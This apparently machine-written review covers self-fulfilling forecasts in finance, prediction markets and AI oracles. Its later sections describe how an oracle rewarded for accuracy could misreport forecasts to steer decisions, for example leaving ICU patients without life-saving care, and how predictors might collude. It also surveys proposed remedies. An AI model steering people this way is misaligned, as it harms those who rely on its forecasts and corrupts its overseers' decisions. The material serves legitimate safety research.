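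Mixon (2009) complicates both accounts. He compared option prices from before the formula existed with modern ones and found much the same patterns, including the skew. If traders priced crash risk before the formula and again after 1987, the years when prices closely fit the formula look like an exception, as one would expect if it had temporarily changed how people priced options. But the finding also suggests that the formula's influence on the pattern was limited and reversible. Mixon also found that the general level of prices is now much closer to the model's, and that option prices fell relative to actual volatility as soon as the Chicago exchange opened. Since the exchange and the formula arrived within weeks of each other, this fall could reflect cheaper, more competitive trading rather than the formula. There is a good case that the formula influenced prices, but we can't test whether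 prices would have followed a different formula if traders had been given one.

### Prediction markets and the size of traders

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as the event's probability. A published price can influence the event like any other forecast, but no single forecaster chooses it. Oesterheld and colleagues show why this difference matters.

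In one model, every trader submits a forecast at the same time. The market's forecast is the average, weighted by each trader's share of the capital, and the event's actual probability depends on that average through the response function. Each trader is then scored on their forecast using a proper scoring rule. A trader with 1% of the capital who raises their forecast by ten percentage points raises the market's forecast by only a tenth of a point, and usually changes the event's probability by even less. Small traders therefore gain almost nothing by trying to steer the event, but are still penalized for inaccurate forecasts, so they treat the outcome as given and forecast it as accurately as they can. If all traders are small, the price ends up close to a fixed point.

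The bandwagon example, whose fixed point is 80%, shows how quickly this works. With the Brier penalty, the model gives these results:

| Traders | Market price | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 82% |
| One with half the capital, the rest tiny | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| Ten of equal size | 80.8% | 80.2% |
| One hundred of equal size | 80.1% | 80.0% |

The trader with half the capital still exaggerates, forecasting 83.8%. The tiny traders forecast the true probability, 80.4%, but the average is too high. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that anyone who wants the true probability should therefore look at the small traders' forecasts instead of the price. But if everyone did so, the price would no longer be what influences the event.

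The model assumes that traders act only once, all know the response function, and have no private information. In a real market, the small traders could keep selling an overpriced contract until its price fell. Having only small traders also does not prevent the market from settling at a bad fixed point. In the bank-run example, such a market could settle near a 90% chance of a run as easily as near 10%.

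Evidence from the 2024 US election is compatible with the concern that large traders distort prices. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 election markets. On PredictIt, which limited each trader to $850 per contract, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 67% on Polymarket, which had no limit. But the platforms also differed in their users and rules, and a rich trader who is mistaken distorts a price as much as one who is trying to steer it.

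### Do published odds change votes?

A forecast of victory could win a candidate votes, as the bandwagon example assumed, or lose them. Nechepurenko reads Rothschild and Malhotra's 2014 article on opinion polls as showing that the effects of public forecasts are mixed, depend on context, and are often overstated. He also cites Farjam's 2021 online voting experiment, which used real political organisations, as evidence of a bandwagon effect on some marginal voters. Both studies concern polls or votes in an experiment, so neither directly measures how betting odds affect a national election.

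Knowing how a forecast affects votes would not be enough to determine the slope, which concerns the chance of winning. Suppose that the final margin varies around the expected one with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and that a favourable forecast adds one point to a candidate's margin. In a tied race, the forecast raises the candidate's chance of victory from 50% to about 60%. If the candidate is already eight points ahead, it raises that chance by only about one percentage point. A small bandwagon effect could therefore matter in a close election but go unnoticed in most others.

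Nechepurenko thinks that odds influence donors, party leaders and journalists more than voters. His main example is Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 race. Polymarket's odds that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate of 27 June to about 50% the next day, and he left the race in July. But donors and party leaders had also watched the debate, and there is no evidence that separates their reaction to it from their reaction to the odds. It is also unclear whether forecasts affected the Brexit referendum or the 2016 US election. Betting markets gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the referendum, and forecasts gave Hillary Clinton 84–90% in October 2016. Complacency among supporters may have hurt both, the forecasts may have been wrong, or the less likely outcome may have happened by chance.

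Nechepurenko proposes an index to identify which price movements will influence people. It combines how long a movement lasts, how one-sided the trading is, and how broadly traders participate. He estimated some of the inputs from verbal descriptions and did not test the index against people's actual behaviour, so it remains a hypothesis. He accepts that the size of any effect on elections is unknown.

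### Betting on what a person will do

Markets about one person's plans should be a good place to look for influence, since that person can see the price and usually controls the result. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 such markets on Manifold, a play-money platform. In each, a user asked about their own future, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The final prices averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of the markets resolved YES, a gap of 4.4 percentage points. Markets about outside events had a gap of 0.9 points. When the researchers compared the two kinds of market at the same price, the difference was 2.2 points.

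The excess came from other people's trading. Nearly all of the markets opened at 50%. During the first day, observers lowered the prices for outside events by 4.5 points on average, towards the rate at which such events happen, but they barely lowered the prices for people's own goals. The gap was even larger where the person never traded. There was no gap in markets on things the person would not want, such as falling ill, although there were only 294 of these.

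So these prices were not fixed points on average. The study did not test whether they influenced anyone. A market priced at 50% might resolve YES 39% of the time because observers were too hopeful and the price had no effect, because the price encouraged people but not enough, or because public support made people feel that they had already succeeded. Each explanation implies a different slope. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on Manifold in which randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks. Repeating that experiment in markets about personal goals, and checking whether the shifted prices changed what people did, would measure the slope directly.

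Traders in these markets can also change an outcome to win a bet. Someone who buys YES at 40% on whether they will go to the gym has a financial incentive to go. That incentive would be just as strong if nobody could see the price, whereas a performative forecast affects the outcome only through people who learn of it. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise distinguish their problem from earlier research on forecasters who manipulate the world after making a prediction.

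When people on Manifold bought shares in markets about themselves, their purchases were on the winning side 4.0 percentage points more often than strangers' purchases in the same markets. Creators of markets about outside events had no such advantage. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether people did better in markets about themselves because they knew their own progress, controlled their own behaviour or decided how the market resolved. The advantage did not clearly earn them more, because they bought late, at prices that already reflected much of what they knew.

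The two kinds of influence need different remedies. Hiding the price until the event is over would stop the forecast from influencing the outcome, but bettors would still have a motive to cause the event themselves. Keeping every trader small makes it unprofitable to steer the outcome through the price, but even a trader with very little capital can profit by causing an event if doing so costs less than the bet would pay.

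## AI systems built only to answer questions

An oracle AI only answers questions and makes predictions. Some researchers have proposed building oracles as a safer alternative to AI systems that pursue goals on their own, since people would still decide what to do with the answers. But Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly sealed-off oracle can influence the world, because its answers affect what people do. If its developers reward it for accuracy, it can earn more reward by steering people towards outcomes that are easy to predict.

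*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is correct for these patients, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% scores best, because it is the closest the model can get to 90% without triggering the extra care. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.13, compared with 0.41 for a forecast just above 70%. A model that chose forecasts for their scores would therefore leave these patients without the extra care that would save most of them.

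Hudson worries that more capable systems could do similar harm on a larger scale by making inflation, crime or health more predictable, and repeats an earlier warning that a dead human is more predictable than a live one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that even a system that only tries to be correct may have several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from, and its answer then determines which one comes true.

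### How steering could arise by accident

Although a model fitted to past data gains nothing by steering, Hudson describes four ways in which steering could develop without anyone intending it.

- **Internal search.** A model may compare several possible forecasts, estimate the score each would earn, and give the one with the highest estimate. Developers might build this search in, or it might emerge from training.
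- **Selection between models.** Developers may keep the versions with the best records, and customers may abandon less accurate products. If those records come from live forecasts, versions that happen to steer have an advantage.
- **Generalization from past data.** A model might learn to aim for a high score. On past events this produces the same forecasts as honesty, and the difference appears only once the model's answers affect events.
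- **Other training methods.** Today's models learn mainly by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. Future developers may use a method that does reward influence.

There is little evidence about how likely any of these is. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test, outside small simulated settings, of whether models trained for accuracy learn to steer outcomes. Related experiments cover parts of the question. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) improved a language model's forecasts by training it on Polymarket questions that had already resolved, so the forecasts could not affect the outcomes. Language models' forecasts do set prices in the laboratory markets of Saxena and colleagues and in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), which reran Heemeijer and colleagues' experiment with language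 models. Those studies compared the models' behaviour with human participants' behaviour and did not test for steering. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a way to detect whether predictions change outcomes, but a forecast can change an outcome without the model exploiting that effect.

The worry that an oracle would steer outcomes therefore rests mostly on the theory of scoring rules. Nobody knows how readily steering would emerge, so several researchers have looked for designs that would give an oracle no reason or no opportunity to steer.

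### Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle" can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each answer has a small chance of "erasure", in which an automated system hides it from people, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down without a reward before people see the answer. The oracle therefore cannot gain by influencing its readers. Under a proper scoring rule, its best answer is what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

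Suppose the candidate in the bandwagon example would have a 70% chance of winning if nobody published a forecast. The counterfactual oracle answers 70%, and publishing that answer raises the chance to 78%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world. People who ask for a forecast know they will read it, so they already know the oracle's assumption is false.

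The error appears in Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and the correct public forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on public ones.

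Heitzig's objection has less force when the question is about a danger. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want warnings that lead them to prevent the predicted harm. In the outbreak example, a counterfactual oracle would answer that an outbreak is certain. Officials would then prevent it, and the answer would be useful because it described what would have happened if they had not acted.

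The design also limits which questions people can ask. The automated system must be able to check the answer, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure. People also cannot respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. The oracle learns only from erasures, so making them rare slows its training.

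Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. This makes elaborate manipulation harder but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, since a single number could start a bank run.

### Asking what would follow from each action

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability of the outcome for each action people might take, instead of a single overall probability. In the intensive care example, the correct conditional forecast is a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Both figures stay correct whatever the staff decide.

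Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. Without further assumptions about how people respond, no weaker condition guarantees a correct forecast. The outbreak example had no correct single forecast, but it has a correct conditional one: an outbreak is certain if officials do nothing and impossible if they act.

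The condition is hard to meet, though. Hudson imagines a diner who asks how much they would enjoy each nearby restaurant. The forecasts could still influence what the diner orders there. For example, a diner who expects a disappointing meal might choose something cheap. Describing the actions in more detail reduces this influence, and Hudson shows that people can search even a very long list of detailed actions with few comparisons. Election forecasts are harder to handle this way because they affect the outcome through the separate decisions of millions of voters.

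Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, ordinary scoring rules may not reward it. Hudson retells an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker can take one of two actions, with success chances of 50% and 25%, and picks whichever has the higher forecast. The forecaster receives the logarithmic score. If it is honest, the decision-maker takes the better action and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the other one, so the false forecast is never tested. The other action's outcome is also easier to predict, which raises the expected score to −0.56.

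The same thing can happen in intensive care. If the forecaster gives honest conditional forecasts, the patient gets extra care and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty is 0.16. The forecaster can lower that penalty to 0.09 by falsely claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, so that the patient doesn't get it.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem when there is a single forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. Boeken and colleagues extend the result to other ways of choosing an action. In some of their cases, the forecaster does best by misreporting its forecast even for the action the decision-maker takes.

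One solution to this problem is for the decision-maker to occasionally choose actions at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested. But the decision-maker must then be willing to sometimes take even terrible actions. Another solution is to reward the forecaster according to how much the decision-maker values the outcome. Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy. This approach requires the decision-maker to write down what they value. It also rewards an AI system for bringing about particular outcomes, which proposals for oracles are meant to avoid.

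Hudson's solution makes two or more predictors compete. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy score minus the average of the others' scores, so the total is always zero. The decision-maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose in Othman and Sandholm's example one predictor is honest and the other claims that the better action has a 20% chance. The decision-maker still sees a forecast of 50% and takes that action. The expected accuracy scores are then −0.69 for the honest predictor and −0.92 for the dishonest one, so the dishonest predictor loses about 0.22 and the honest one gains as much.

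If both predictors give this false forecast, the decision-maker takes the worse action and both score zero. Either one could then gain 0.22 by switching to a truthful one. Steering the decision-maker towards a more predictable action no longer benefits either predictor, because it raises both accuracy scores and the gains cancel.

Hudson proves that when no predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts, the decision-maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can work, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

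The proof assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. A predictor that knows more than its rival about certain actions can expect to win when the decision-maker takes them, so it has a reason to steer the decision-maker towards them. Collusion is also a concern, because the predictors' scores add up to zero whether or not they lie. They cannot all gain by agreeing on a lie, but if copies of one model told the same lie for some other reason, the scoring rule would not penalise them as a group.

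Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training accounted for each forecast's effect on the decision, so ordinary training rewarded models for steering it. Models trained this way became the most accurate about the actions taken. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results improved.

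Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned it. The most effective version compared two slightly different forecasts from the same model, and it reduced steering faster than removing the incentive did. These results are encouraging for the remedy, but they cannot show whether steering would arise by accident, because Hudson built in the incentive to steer. The competing forecasts also came from a single model, so the experiments are a weak test of what happens when predictors have very different information.

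### Keeping consequences out of training

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called the Scientist AI. Its main part, the Predictor, learns from a fixed dataset to estimate the probabilities that follow from that dataset and a broad set of starting assumptions. Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor according to what happens when people use its answers. This rule would prevent the selection between models that worries Hudson. Developers may still add the observed results of past answers to a later version's dataset, so the process can resemble retraining across versions.

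The Predictor also has to forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats each possible answer as an intervention and estimates the response function, that is, how likely an event would be if the system announced 10%, 20% and so on. Separate code, called the Scaffold, uses these estimates to look for a fixed point. If there are several, it chooses one using written rules that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank-run example, this rule would select the 10% forecast if the designers had listed a bank run as a harm. A further check, the Guardrail, withholds any answer that would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by too much.

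Bengio and colleagues prove that if the starting assumptions treat two futures as interchangeable, swapping them leaves their ideal set of probabilities unchanged, so in that sense it favours neither. This rules out some steering, but not all. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and any chance from 25% to 75% that the Predictor announces for an upward move becomes the actual chance. A Predictor with the required symmetry cannot draw the number towards 10 from both sides, because it would have to treat −10 in the same way, but it could still draw the number towards 0.

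Their main theorem concerns the imperfect Predictors that real training would produce. It counts a Predictor as dangerous if using it would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a chosen limit, even with the Guardrail in place. The theorem states that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

When the possible Predictors are grouped by their training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the most by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors in any group. The proof adds up the groups and takes only a few lines. The bound is useful only if R is tiny and C is not too large. Bengio and colleagues argue that both conditions hold but have not proved either for a real system. They also assume that the Guardrail would keep the total risk low if it used the ideal probabilities, and that nobody has chosen the data or the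 starting assumptions to steer the results.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. For example, a chatbot might damage 100 users' mental health only if the Guardrail wrongly approved 100 of its replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, a single false belief about what is harmful to people could cause all 10,000 errors.

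The argument for a tiny R applies to harms that require many errors or very large ones, but a single self-fulfilling forecast might start a bank run once published. Safety would then depend on the Guardrail evaluating that forecast correctly.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Even with audited rules, the system has to choose which self-fulfilling forecast to announce. Heitzig would remove that choice by having it report a set of probabilities, fixed in advance by a rule. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced, but 0.8 is unstable. Repeated corrections would move a forecast slightly below 0.8 down to 0.1 and one slightly above it up to 0.9. If the system picked one of these numbers, it would help decide what happens to the startup.

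Under Heitzig's rule, the system reports the smallest set of probabilities that reproduces itself. A set reproduces itself if it consists of exactly the chances of success that could result when readers act on any part of it or on no answer at all. Readers then cannot make the answer wrong by narrowing it down, and each probability in the set would result from some reading of it. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a result about ordered collections, guarantees that a smallest such set exists, even if people's responses change abruptly.

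In the example, the startup has a 0.4 chance if the system gives no answer. Announcing 0.4 lowers the chance to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 lowers it to about 0.23, and the sequence continues towards 0.1. The smallest set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. It excludes 0.8 and 0.9 because corrections starting from 0.4 never reach them.

The answer is often simpler if the system is allowed to report only ranges without gaps. Suppose higher forecasts never lower the actual chance, and announcing a range has no stronger effect than announcing some single value within it. The reported range then runs from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach. For the bandwagon candidate with a 70% chance before any forecast, the system would report 70% to 80%.

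Heitzig also offers a version of the rule that includes every fixed point. For the startup, it gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90, which is little help to an investor who needs at least an even chance of success. Heitzig's model assumes that ambiguity unsettles the founder, so announcing the full range leaves the startup with about a 41% chance of success, compared with 10% after a forecast of 0.10 and 90% after a forecast of 0.90.

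The smallest set is more informative, but the founder would not learn from it that a confident forecast could have made success likely. Heitzig leaves open which version is better. Designers would therefore still make a choice that affects the founder, but they would make it before anyone asked about her startup.

The proposal also requires the system to predict how people would respond to every set it might report, even though it observes an outcome only for the set it does report. The rule ignores whether outcomes are good or bad, so it gives the system no reason to choose the forecast that would save a bank. Under the version that includes every fixed point, the system would report that the chance of a run was between 10% and 90%, which might be enough to make depositors withdraw their money.
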